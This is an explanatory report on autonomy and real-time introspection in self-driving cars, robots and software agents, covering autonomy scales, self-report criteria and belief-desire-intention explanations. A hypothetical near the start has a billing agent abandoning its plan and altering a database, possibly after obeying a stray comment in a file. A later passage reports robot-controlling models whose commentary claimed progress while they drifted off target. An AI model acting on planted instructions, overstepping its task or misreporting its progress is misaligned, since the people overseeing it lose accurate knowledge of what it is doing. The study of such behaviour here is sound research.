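# Autonomy and real-time introspection in robots and AI agents

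## How autonomous robots and AI agents decide what to do

An autonomous machine chooses and carries out actions over time without a person directing each one. Examples include self-driving taxis, planetary rovers, and software agents that programmers leave running on long jobs. An introspective machine can detect its own internal states and report them accurately. It does so in real time if the report arrives soon enough for somebody to use it. A machine can have either ability without the other, and two hypothetical cases show why people might want both.

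A self-driving car is travelling along a dry, empty street at 50 kilometres an hour when it brakes hard. Its passenger looks up and sees no obstacle. The software may have classified a shadow as a child or predicted that a parked van would pull out, or a failed wheel sensor may have triggered a precautionary stop. The passenger should sit still if the cause was a shadow, but may want to get out if it was the sensor.

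An engineer asks a software agent to move a company's billing records into a new database. Two hours in, with half the tables copied, the agent drops its plan and starts altering the old database. It may have hit an error that made the plan unworkable, treated a stray comment in a file as an instruction, or lost track of a task it began hundreds of steps earlier.

To explain its action immediately and truthfully, each machine would need access to the internal state that caused the action, a way to put that state into words, and enough time to answer. The car would have to answer before the passenger reaches for the door. The agent has more time, but the engineer still needs the answer before the agent overwrites anything. Truth is harder to achieve than speed, because a car could announce "pedestrian ahead" at every sudden stop and often be right, even if the announcement had no link to the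 state that caused the braking. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks of AI in physical machines, calls explanations crucial in a similar case, when an autonomous vehicle suddenly changes lanes.

### Degrees of autonomy

Kim, Anthis and Sebo complain in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* that robotics researchers have mostly treated autonomy as a single quantity, the degree to which a robot operates without human intervention. *Autonomy*, a chapter of an online survey of human-robot interaction, reproduces the best-known scale of this kind, the engineer Tom Sheridan's ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out an action if the human approves it, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

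At levels 7 to 9 of Sheridan's scale, the computer acts on its own, and the levels differ only in what it tells the human afterwards. At level 7 it always informs the human, at level 8 only if the human asks, and at level 9 only if the computer decides to. Reporting decreases as autonomy increases because the scale was drawn that way, which does not show that a machine acting on its own must do so without reporting.

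A single number also leaves out how autonomy varies between a system's subtasks. *Autonomy* cites the researchers Miller and Parasuraman, who say such scales work best for one subtask at a time. A car may steer itself while the passenger picks the destination, and an agent may run tests freely but need permission to delete a table. A task force of the US Defense Science Board went further and advised the Pentagon to stop debating levels of autonomy, partly because a mission consists of many functions running at once, each with its own split between human and computer.

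*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) usefully separates two everyday senses of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when a person can live independently. Self-direction is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region. A machine can have much of one and little of the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed, but a large team of engineers managed them step by step because mistakes would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, gives a machine more freedom than its abilities warrant. Both self-sufficiency and self-direction also depend on the task and the conditions. A thermostat has a high degree of both in an ordinary building, but it would not in Antarctica.

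Even when the balance is right, they argue, people work badly with a capable machine they cannot follow. They borrow the phrase "strong silent automation" from David Woods, one of the four authors, for equipment whose operators cannot anticipate what it will do next. Introspection would help here, because a true report of the machine's state, which the engineer with the half-copied database lacks, would let an operator know when to give the machine more freedom and when to give it less.

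### Neglect tolerance

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposes measuring a robot's autonomy by how long its user can ignore it. The robot's current performance, such as the speed at which it closes in on a target, tends to fall as time passes since the user last paid attention. Neglect tolerance is the time that passes before performance drops below the lowest acceptable level.

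Their example is a robot that accepts a compass heading, drives until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops. Its neglect tolerance is roughly the time it takes to reach the next obstacle. Packing the rocks closer together shortens that time, but enlarging the field while keeping the same density of rocks does not change it. Neglect tolerance therefore depends on both the robot and its setting.

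From neglect tolerance Olsen and Goodrich derive the share of a person's time that the robot takes up:

attention demand = interaction effort ÷ (interaction effort + neglect tolerance)

If a person spends one minute instructing a robot that then works alone for nine, the robot's demand on their attention is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or a tenth. The inverse, ten, is an estimate of how many such robots one person could run. A manually driven car has a neglect tolerance close to zero, so its demand is close to 1.

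The measure's inventors point out its weaknesses. Slowing a robot down raises its neglect tolerance because it takes longer to reach trouble, while a nervous user lowers it by stepping in early. The most important weakness for introspection is that a robot that scores itself by its speed towards the target will score well while it drives into a dead end. In the inventors' experiments, users often spotted this problem before the robot did. If asked how things were going, such a robot could report its internal score accurately and still mislead people, because the score doesn't reflect the dead end.

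### From sensing to braking

Most robots run some version of a loop. In a self-driving car, cameras, radar and laser scanners produce a stream of numbers. Estimation software combines these into a best guess about where the car is, what else is on the road and how fast each thing is moving, along with how likely each guess is to be right. A planner then compares possible paths and picks one. A controller turns that path into steering angle and brake pressure, the car moves, and the loop starts again as the sensors pick up the changed scene.

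The unexplained braking could have started at any point in this loop. The radar may have returned a false echo. If the radar was working correctly, the estimator may have assigned a one-in-three chance that a shadow was a child. Or the estimate may have been sound, and the planner gave too much weight to a small risk. The passenger would feel the same jolt in each case, but the explanation "I saw something in the road" would be true in only one of them.

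Robot builders have disagreed about how much of the loop a machine needs. Early robots such as Shakey sensed, planned and then acted. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, Ronald Arkin and others introduced behaviour-based robotics, which builds robots from small modules that map sensor readings directly to actions, sometimes with no internal picture of the world. According to *Autonomy*, many researchers now combine the two approaches, putting slow reasoning about plans and goals on top of fast reactive modules.

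Such layering complicates self-report. Suppose a low-level collision module brakes hard, and the planner above it gets the information only afterwards. If the part of the system that talks to passengers can read only the planner, its explanation of the braking will be a guess, though it may sound convincing. If the module has no internal model of the world, it can report little beyond the sensor reading that triggered it.

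The layers also run at very different speeds. In *Claude plays robotics*, a set of experiments at the AI company Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let language models control robots at several levels, from the torque of individual motors up to commands such as "walk forward". They estimated that controlling a legged robot's joints directly would take about 83 commands a second. The language models managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the experimenters paused the simulator while each model worked out its next move. At those rates, the robot would need some 200 to 400 joint corrections between one model output and the next. A language model that reports on such a robot could therefore check the faster layers only occasionally, whatever the deadline for its reports.

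### Policies, networks and activations

In robotics, a policy is whatever turns observations into the next action. A thermostat's policy can be a single rule, such as switching on the heating below 19 degrees. A modern walking robot's policy is usually a neural network, which is too complex to write as a one-line rule.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a camera image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than by programmers. It starts from random values and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs improve. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the intermediate results,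 called activations, change with each new image.

If a neural network made the car brake, the immediate cause was a pattern of activations that lasted a fraction of a second. Such systems are opaque in large part because no engineer assigned a meaning to any single number in that pattern.

A vision-language-action model is a larger kind of policy. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the plate on the stove", and produces the movements of a robot arm. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short chunk of text. Perlo and colleagues explain that a vision-language-action model works the same way, except that some of its tokens stand for movements. In the arm experiments of Berman and colleagues, each movement command consisted of seven numbers. The basic design does not require the network to output a description of what it is doing or why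 at any point between receiving the images and producing those numbers.

### The same loop in software

A software agent runs through a similar loop, though it has no motors. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that controls how the model runs. In the billing job, the harness sends the model the engineer's request, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far. The model replies with text that includes a tool call, such as a command to copy one table. The harness executes the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Reading the result corresponds to sensing, and making the tool call corresponds to acting. Estimating and planning happen inside the network, and often also in text that the model writes before it acts.

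That text contains the agent's plan in plain English, and often a reason when the agent changes course, so the agent looks far easier to question than the car. But the network's activations produced both the stated reason and the change of course. A fluent reason is weak evidence by itself, so researchers have to test whether it is the real cause.

The two kinds of machine are also starting to become less distinct. Most robots today run an onboard control model that engineers have fitted to that particular body. In *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT researcher Phillip Isola (2026) expects general language models to start operating robots from the cloud, as one more tool alongside web search and calculators. He grants that delay and unreliability are still obstacles, especially where safety is at stake, but suspects that both can be overcome. A robot run this way would produce the same kind of running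 text as the billing agent, and the same doubt would apply to that text.

### How far machines now work unaided

The robotaxi company Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state figures reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Two months later, the state's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from freeways after its cars entered work zones, and the company paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). In the terms of Bradshaw and colleagues, the regulator judged that the cars' self-direction exceeded their self-sufficiency on freeways, and restricted their self-direction there.

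General-purpose models are less capable when they control robot bodies. In tests that Berman and colleagues published in July 2026, the best model finished 5.5% of kitchen tasks when it moved the arm directly, and no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. Results improved greatly when the models could supervise a pretrained policy. With a real four-legged robot, no model completed a lap of an office corridor. Some older models drifted away from a target table while their real-time commentary described them as getting closer. Isola thinks models released since then are beginning to overcome these limits.

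The usual yardstick for software agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR says this measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can run alone. METR also says that when agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people.

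Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Faisal (2026) gives the headline figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. These gains are clearest where a computer can check the answer. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds, however, that the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to borderline within a year. Similarly, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models tried work tasks from the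 research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked on its own before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. This increase was smooth, even when new models came out. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

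The same data offer weak evidence of self-monitoring. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic suggests that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Whether it does seems the right test of the claim, since an agent could also learn to ask questions whenever a request looks complicated, without detecting anything about itself.

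People are thus giving longer and harder tasks to machines whose decisions form in activations that no one can simply read. Can the system that acts also report on itself accurately and in real time, and how much speed or skill would it lose by doing so?

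## What counts as introspection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states, but notes that philosophers accept no simple definition. Someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has learned about her own mind, but few people would call this introspection. Many philosophers therefore also require that the process be fairly direct, detect a state that already existed, and take some special effort.

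A workable definition of introspection for machines is that a system detects and reports its internal states, and the process that produces the report depends on those states. This definition still requires that the state already existed, but it no longer requires effort, so a monitor that runs all the time can qualify. It uses "internal" where philosophers use "mental", so we can apply it to a route planner without first deciding whether the planner has a mind.

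### Logging, monitoring, transparency, interpretability and explanation

Other practices also tell people what is going on inside a machine, and engineers sometimes use the same word for them.

| Practice | Who looks | At what | By what route | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | The machine itself | Its own internal states | A connection running from the state to the report | While the state lasts, or just after |
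| Logging | Nobody, until someone opens the file | Values that a programmer chose in advance | Ordinary code copies them to a file | Recording at once, reading later |
| Outside monitoring | A person or a separate program | Behaviour, sensor readings, outputs | Comparison with what is normal | During operation |
| Transparency | A person | The machine's rules or design | Reading them, because the builders kept them legible | Any time, even before the machine runs |
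| Interpretability | A researcher with special tools | Activations and weights | Analysis from outside the network | Usually afterwards, sometimes live |
| After-the-fact explanation | The machine or another program | The action and its circumstances | Inference to a plausible cause | After the decision |

Roboticists have often applied the word "introspection" to the third row. In *Intrinsic Robotic Introspection*, Pitsillos, Pore and colleagues (2020) criticise earlier "introspective" robots for relying on software modules that evaluated the robot's execution, which they call an outside view. They instead trained a second network to compress the activations of a simulated robot arm's perception network, and fed the result to the component that chose the arm's next behaviour. In one variant, the arm reached 80% success at picking up and placing a block after about 700 training episodes,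 compared with 2,000 for the original design. The system met only the detection part of introspection, because it didn't report its internal states to anyone.

The line between interpretability and introspection is harder to draw, since a network can learn to explain either itself or another network. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li imagines a medical model that diagnoses acid reflux partly because the user suggested it. The model might report this influence when asked, or a separate explainer might detect it. Li counts the model as introspective only if it explains itself better than a second model could with equal resources and the same access to the first model's inputs and outputs. Experimenters can measure this advantage, whereas the mere fact that the model produced the explanation is weak evidence of introspection.

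Explanation has a different aim from introspection. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) treats explanation as communication, in which the robot works out what the user believes and supplies what is missing. In the paper's example, a user asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the fridge. A good answer is that the user's brother drank the cold one that morning. That answer could give the user the missing information even if the brother had nothing to do with the robot's choice of route. Calling the answer introspective makes a further claim about where it came from.

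### Plausible reasons in people

People explain their own choices fluently but are often wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and then named a detergent. Such cues doubled the frequency of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. When asked why they had said Tide, students replied that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

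Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a choice, they usually rely on a theory about what would plausibly cause it, as an onlooker would. These explanations are correct when the plausible cause is also the real one. Similarly, if a car announced "pedestrian ahead" at every sudden stop, the announcement would often be correct.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* criticizes the experiments, arguing that similar answers from participants and onlookers are a confounded test of whether participants have access to their own cognitive processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking study against introspection have misidentified introspection's proper targets. Nisbett and Wilson themselves granted that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies could not show that accurate reports are impossible.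 They also confined their doubts to what people know about the causes of their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they thought people could know their attitudes and current sensations with near certainty.

That restriction seems worth keeping for machines, because a software agent might report its current plan correctly and still be wrong about why it dropped the previous one.

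### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four criteria for a language model's description of its own state. The first is accuracy. A model fails this criterion if it claims knowledge it lacks or misdescribes how it did a calculation.

The second is grounding, which means the description would have been different if the state had been different. A model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the usual network design for such systems), but it learned the phrase in training, not by inspecting its own architecture.

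The third criterion, internality, requires the influence to run inside the network and not through text the model has already written. For example, a model that has been jailbroken, or tricked by a user into ignoring its restrictions, may notice this by reading its own strange replies. Lindsey considers that useful, but it doesn't meet the criterion because the model is relying on text from which another reader could draw the same conclusion.

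Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, excludes true reports that a model makes without registering its own state. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it towards the word "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", an ordinary way to start an answer, and the stimulation then makes "love" the next word. The report meets the first three criteria because it is true, it depends on the stimulated state, and the state's influence doesn't pass through earlier text. But the model registered nothing about its own state before the last word. To meet the fourth criterion, it would need to represent the state internally as a state, something like "a thought about love", before or during the report.

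Lindsey looks for evidence of this by asking a model whether it notices any unexpected thought. A tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes", so answering "yes" requires a further step, which some Claude models managed on about a fifth of trials. Lindsey concedes that this evidence is indirect and that the experiments do not demonstrate a metacognitive representation.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

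Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, adopt a less demanding definition, which they call lightweight. Under this definition, an accurate self-report is introspective if a causal process connects it to the state it describes. In one of their cases, a model could correctly identify its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. This setting controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words.

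Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that this standard is too easy to meet. They say a process is introspective only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) adds that a model told to write a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, which suggests that it infers the temperature from the kind of text.

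Philosophers call this kind of advantage privileged access, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* illustrates it with hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to judge from your expression, your words or a physiological measurement. According to Van Duijn and colleagues, the evidence that language models have such access to their own states is mixed.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Lindsey's grounding and internality conditions are roughly equivalent to privileged access, since they exclude reports that a model could derive from its input or its earlier output. But everything a neural network does depends on its internal states. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its own activations, and nobody calls that introspecting on its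 representation of sentiment. A model could also predict how it would answer a question by working out the answer internally. An outsider might be unable to predict the answer as well, but the model's prediction would come from processing the question rather than from examining its own states.

Their second condition, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a state that is about another of the system's states, such as "my answer was a guess". A dependable connection between the two states is not enough. They illustrate this with the bimetallic strip in old thermostats, which bends as it warms. Calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

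Singh and colleagues admit they have no direct test for the second condition. They suggest the case would be stronger if a representation of "my processing is abnormal" responded to many kinds of abnormality, if other parts of the system used it as information about the system's own processing (for instance, by hedging an answer), and if experimenters could separate the state it is supposedly about from the cue that triggers it. In their own experiments, models that detected tampering with their activations often mistook a manipulative prompt for tampering, so they may have detected only that something was odd.

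### Reflection in programming languages

The clearest mechanical case is what computer scientists call reflection, which is found in ordinary software. Any program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and of its own running, and act on those descriptions. *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I* (Smith, 1982) showed how to build a system that reasons about its own inferences, and *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984) sets out what such a system needs.

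An introspective program needs an account of itself, stored inside itself. Events in the program must update that account, and changes to the account must alter the program. The program also needs a vantage point far enough back to see itself but close enough to see the details. Smith compares this to capsizing a canoe in rapids and swimming ashore to work out what went wrong. A general description of yourself would be useless. You need to know what you were doing when you capsized, and your conclusion has to change how you paddle.

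A debugger, the tool programmers use to examine a running program, has the first half of this connection automatically. It reads stack frames, the records of which procedure called which. Smith points out that these records are always true because the program uses them to run. The debugger doesn't rely on a separate description that could become inaccurate.

Maes, in *Computational reflection*, describes a program that reports a problem as well as detecting it. The program searches upwards through a family tree of data items, but a user has accidentally made the tree circular, so the search would never end. When a monitor detects the resulting memory overflow, a second procedure checks whether the search is looping. If it is, the procedure halts the search and prints a message tracing the loop. If the tree is just very large, the search continues with more memory.

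By the working definition, this program introspects in real time. It can do so because its programmer decided in advance which internal facts matter and what to call them. Even then, Maes notes, a self-representation is never complete. A trained neural network's activations cause its behaviour just as stack frames cause a program's, but nobody has specified what the activations mean. Singh and colleagues raise the same issue about language models. The models certainly use their internal states, but it is an open question whether they also represent them.

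### What philosophers would accept from a machine

These disagreements follow older ones about human introspection. On the inner-sense view of David Armstrong and William Lycan, introspection resembles perception turned inwards. Armstrong called it a "self-scanning process in the brain", quick, simple and nearly continuous. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simpler mechanism, which copies the content of a desire, adds "I desire that" to the front and stores the result as a belief. An engineer could build either into a self-driving car as a monitor that reads and reports the planner's current goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman objected that Nichols and Stich never explain how their mechanism tells a desire from a belief. Programmers label the two in hand-written software, but Goldman's objection applies to a trained network because it has no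 such labels.

David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory models introspection on thinking instead of perceiving. The system must have a thought about its own state, such as "I am expecting that van to pull out". A monitor that merely passed a signal along would not be enough, because the car would need a state with that content, and presumably one it could reason with. Lindsey's fourth criterion is similar, and Lindsey notes that some writers call metacognitive representations higher-order thoughts.

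Peter Carruthers denies that we have special access to our beliefs and desires, though he allows it for inner speech and mental images. He thinks we work out what we believe by interpreting ourselves, with the same abilities we use to interpret other people. On this account, a software agent that reads its own record and concludes that it must have given up on the migration after the third error would know itself the way people do. This is the easiest account for a machine to satisfy, but the agent could still make the shoppers' mistake, because a sensible interpretation can be false.

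The transparency account, which is unrelated to transparency in the sense of legible design, says that we learn what we believe by looking outwards. Gareth Evans observed that people who are asked whether they think there will be a third world war consider the world rather than their own minds. Alex Byrne turned this into a rule: if P, believe that you believe that P. A car could easily follow the rule. If a passenger asked whether it believed there was a child in the road, it would consult its current estimate of the road and answer accordingly. The answer would be reliable because the same estimate guides the driving. But suppose the car brakes for a shadow, and five seconds later the passenger asks the same question, wanting to know what the car believed when it braked. The car would consult its current estimate, find an empty road, and truthfully answer that it believes there is no child.

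Singh and colleagues aim their criticism at the first two views, on which a system inspects its own states. They grant that a machine could meet the inferential standard more easily, but they don't think people mean that standard when claiming that introspective awareness has emerged in language models.

### Hard cases

A battery gauge on a delivery robot reads 23%. The reading is accurate, depends on the charge and doesn't pass through any of the robot's earlier outputs, so the gauge barely meets the working definition of introspection. It fails every stronger test, because a technician with a voltmeter could measure the charge just as well, the robot doesn't represent the reading as a fact about itself, and philosophers would class charge with the body and not the mind. If the robot announces that it is turning back because its battery is low, it is making a claim about a decision, and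 to do that reliably it needs access to its planner as well as its battery.

Singh and colleagues devised the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a model's activations passes a threshold. It shows that a reliable report can come from a mechanism with no self-monitoring in it. The message contains the word "my" only because a programmer typed it. If tampering always pushes the size past the threshold and nothing else does, the rule will never be wrong. But the rule detects only size, so it would give a false report if an unusual input pushed the size past the threshold without tampering, and it would miss a subtle alteration that left the size unchanged.

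A robot that reads its own log may or may not be introspecting, depending on what the log records. If the code that stopped the wheels also wrote "sensor fault" to the file, a report based on that entry counts as introspection because it depends on the real cause. Anyone who opened the file would learn the same thing, so the robot has no privileged access, but the report is just as useful to a passenger. If the log lists only actions, the robot has to guess at the cause, as Carruthers thinks people do. A report based on last week's log is about the robot's past, so it doesn't count as introspection either.

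The last case is a car in which a separate module explains the planner's decisions. Whether this is introspection or outside monitoring depends partly on whether "the system" means the planner or the whole car, but I doubt this choice matters much. The module's inputs matter far more. A module that reads the planner's own variables, including which risk determined its decision, works as an inner sense for the car, while one that receives only the camera images and the braking will produce the explanation a sensible onlooker would give. Engineers can tell the two apart by changing the planner's reason for stopping while keeping the scene the same, since a module whose explanation doesn't change is confabulating.

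### Which definition to use

An engineer mainly needs reports that are accurate, grounded and early enough to use. Internality is optional, because an agent that notices from its own transcript that it has wandered off the task has learned something just as useful as if it had detected the problem inside the network. Privileged access is best treated as a question of resources, as Li suggests. Self-report is worth using where it reveals faults that an outside monitor would miss or need more resources to find. Where the two do equally well, I would choose the outside monitor, because a fault in the machine is less likely to corrupt the monitor's reports.

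But engineers can't ignore second-order computation entirely. An alarm that responds to a cue that usually accompanies a fault, rather than to the fault itself, may pass every laboratory test and then miss the first fault that occurs without the cue. The evidence Singh and colleagues ask for, especially evidence that separates a state from its usual cue, would also help engineers predict when an alarm will stop working.

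A claim that a machine is aware of itself requires much more. The machine must have privileged access, or it would know nothing about itself that an onlooker doesn't. It must also have a state that is about its own states. Good answers cannot establish that it has one, because a threshold rule could give the same answers. Singh and colleagues therefore want evidence about the mechanism as well as the behaviour. They are hopeful about getting it because researchers can observe every computation in a language model, which nobody can do with a person. Even a positive result would leave open whether the machine experiences anything, and Lindsey's experiments do not try to answer that question.

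## Systems built from explicit beliefs and goals

The oldest way to build a machine that can report on itself is to store its beliefs, goals and plans as statements that a program can read. The program acts on these statements and also looks them up to answer questions. Like Smith's debugger, it doesn't need a separate description of itself that could fall out of date.

John McCarthy made the classic case for this approach in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995). He treated a robot's self-consciousness as storing the right facts about its own mental processes, and asked which facts it would need to do the jobs people give it. He acknowledged that no program of this kind existed yet, although some programs had parts of what was needed.

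### What a robot should know about itself

McCarthy (1997), in *Todd Moody's Zombies*, lists the main kinds of self-knowledge. A robot should keep a journal of physical and mental events so it can look up what it used to believe and do. It should also be able to form sentences about its goals. A program can work through a list of subgoals without this ability, so McCarthy required the list to be "observable and not merely obeyable". A robot that can observe its intentions can reason about them. For example, once it has decided to take the lift, it can stop considering staircases.

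The robot also needs a record of how it reached each belief, because most of its beliefs will be reasonable guesses that new information could overturn. Suppose a delivery robot believes that room 305 is occupied because the lights are on. If it then learns that the lights are on a timer, it can use the record to find the belief it needs to reconsider. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) proposes a vocabulary for storing such justifications.

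It is harder for a robot to establish what it doesn't know than what it knows. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, gives the example of a telephone number. A robot can establish that it knows the number by ordinary deduction. To establish that it can't work the number out, it must show that the number doesn't follow from its beliefs. That is true only if the beliefs are consistent, which, by Gödel's theorem, the robot can't prove from those beliefs alone. McCarthy's solution is for the robot to conclude only that, if its beliefs are consistent, the number doesn't follow from them.

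In *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, Schubert (2005) suggests a more practical method: the robot runs its normal, limited search for an answer and, if the search fails, concludes that it doesn't know. Schubert warns against treating a missing record as proof that nothing happened. If someone asks whether the phone rang and the robot has no record of it, the robot should check that it was itself switched on and within earshot before answering no.

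In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) argues that machines could have far more self-awareness than people, because engineers can give a program access to all of the machine's memory. A robot could also know the limits of that access. Unlike a plain battery gauge, it might store the statement "if my battery runs low, I will be aware of it", and withdraw it when the battery sensor breaks. McCarthy thought the main hardware a machine needed for awareness of its ongoing activity was a clock interrupt, which regularly pauses one program so that another can run. A supervising program could then inspect and correct a program that was driving a car.

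### Belief-desire-intention agents

The belief-desire-intention architecture, or BDI, implements part of McCarthy's list. Beliefs are what the program treats as true, such as "the lift is out of service". Desires are the states it is supposed to bring about, and intentions are the goals and plans it has committed to. A system called PRS was one of the first implementations, according to *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026). Robot builders often simplify the scheme. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), for example, treats desires and goals as the same because its robot has a fixed set of tasks and adopts all of them.

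A programmer also supplies a library of plans. Each plan has three parts: a trigger, a condition that must hold before the program can use the plan, and a body of actions and subgoals. The program updates its beliefs from the sensors, finds a plan whose trigger and condition match, commits to it and carries out its next step. If that step is a subgoal, the program looks for a plan that achieves it.

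### A worked example: "Why did you take the stairs?"

Suppose a legged delivery robot has to take a parcel from reception to room 305. Its delivery plan has three steps: collect the parcel, reach the third floor and hand the parcel over. To reach the third floor, it can ride the lift if the lift is working, climb the stairs if they are clear, or ask the porter to carry the parcel if the porter is on duty. Its program stores the following trace.

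| Time | Current goal | Relevant beliefs | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Deliver the parcel | There is a parcel for room 305 | Adopts the delivery plan |
| 10:01 | Collect the parcel | The parcel is at reception | Picks it up |
| 10:02 | Reach the third floor | The lift is out of service, the stairs are clear, the porter is on duty | Rules out the lift, ranks the stairs above the porter, commits to the stairs |
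| 10:03 | Reach the third floor | The parcel is on board | Climbs the stairs |

Someone on the landing asks, "Why did you take the stairs?" Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives rules for answering such questions by collecting the goals, beliefs and preferences that led to an action. Applied to this trace, they work as follows:

1. The program checks that the action is in the trace. If it weren't, the answer would be "I didn't".
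2. It works upwards from the action to the goals it served. It skips "reach the third floor", because that is only a choice between options and the option taken is more informative. It keeps "deliver the parcel".
3. It collects the conditions that made the action possible. The parcel was at reception and the stairs were clear. It leaves out "the parcel is on board", because the earlier step of picking up the parcel made that true.
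4. It examines the options it didn't take. The lift's condition was false, so it adds "the lift was out of service". The porter was available, so it adds a preference for the stairs over the porter.

The program can then fill in a sentence template: "I was delivering a parcel from reception. The lift was out of service, the stairs were clear, and I prefer the stairs to asking the porter."

If the person had asked "Why the stairs instead of the lift?", Winikoff's newer rules would have shortened the answer. They remove goals that both options serve and the conditions of earlier actions, so the answer would no longer mention the delivery or the reception desk. It would still include the preference over the porter, which has nothing to do with the lift but belongs to the same choice. In Winikoff's example of an agent fetching coffee, this kind of question reduces the answer from six items to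 two.

The answer about the stairs is grounded, because the stored belief about the lift both led the robot to rule out the lift and supplied the explanation. The belief may still be false. If the robot had misread a notice on the lift door, it would be wrong about the lift but would still report correctly why it chose the stairs.

Winikoff's basic rule infers the preference from the choice. Since the porter was available and the program chose the stairs, the rule assumes that it valued the stairs more. In the trace above, the program did compare the two, but if it had run the first usable plan in its library, "I prefer the stairs" would be a confabulation. The designer can prevent this by marking the options as an ordered list. The program's explanation then includes only the earlier options that were unavailable and states no preference.

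A program can give such answers with very little understanding of itself. Schubert's example is SHRDLU, an early program by Terry Winograd. It could explain its actions but, in Schubert's view, didn't really understand its explanations. Schubert reserves the term "explicit self-awareness" for systems that can reason with facts about themselves as freely as with other facts.

### The metacognitive loop

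A robot can explain every choice it makes and still fail to notice that its choices aren't working. Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, mention a driverless vehicle that, in a race run by the US defence research agency DARPA, repeatedly tried to drive through a fence it couldn't detect. If the vehicle had expected to move forward, it could have noticed that something was wrong without detecting the fence.

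Their remedy, the metacognitive loop, has three stages: note an anomaly, assess it and guide the response. The program stores its expectations as beliefs so that it can notice anomalies. For example, the delivery robot might expect to be on the third floor by 10:06. If its position sensor puts it on the second-floor landing at that time, the program can find the contradiction between its beliefs with a simple search. It then compares the anomaly with a list of known types and picks one of the repairs stored for that type. If nothing matches, it can ask for help, use trial and error, or give up.

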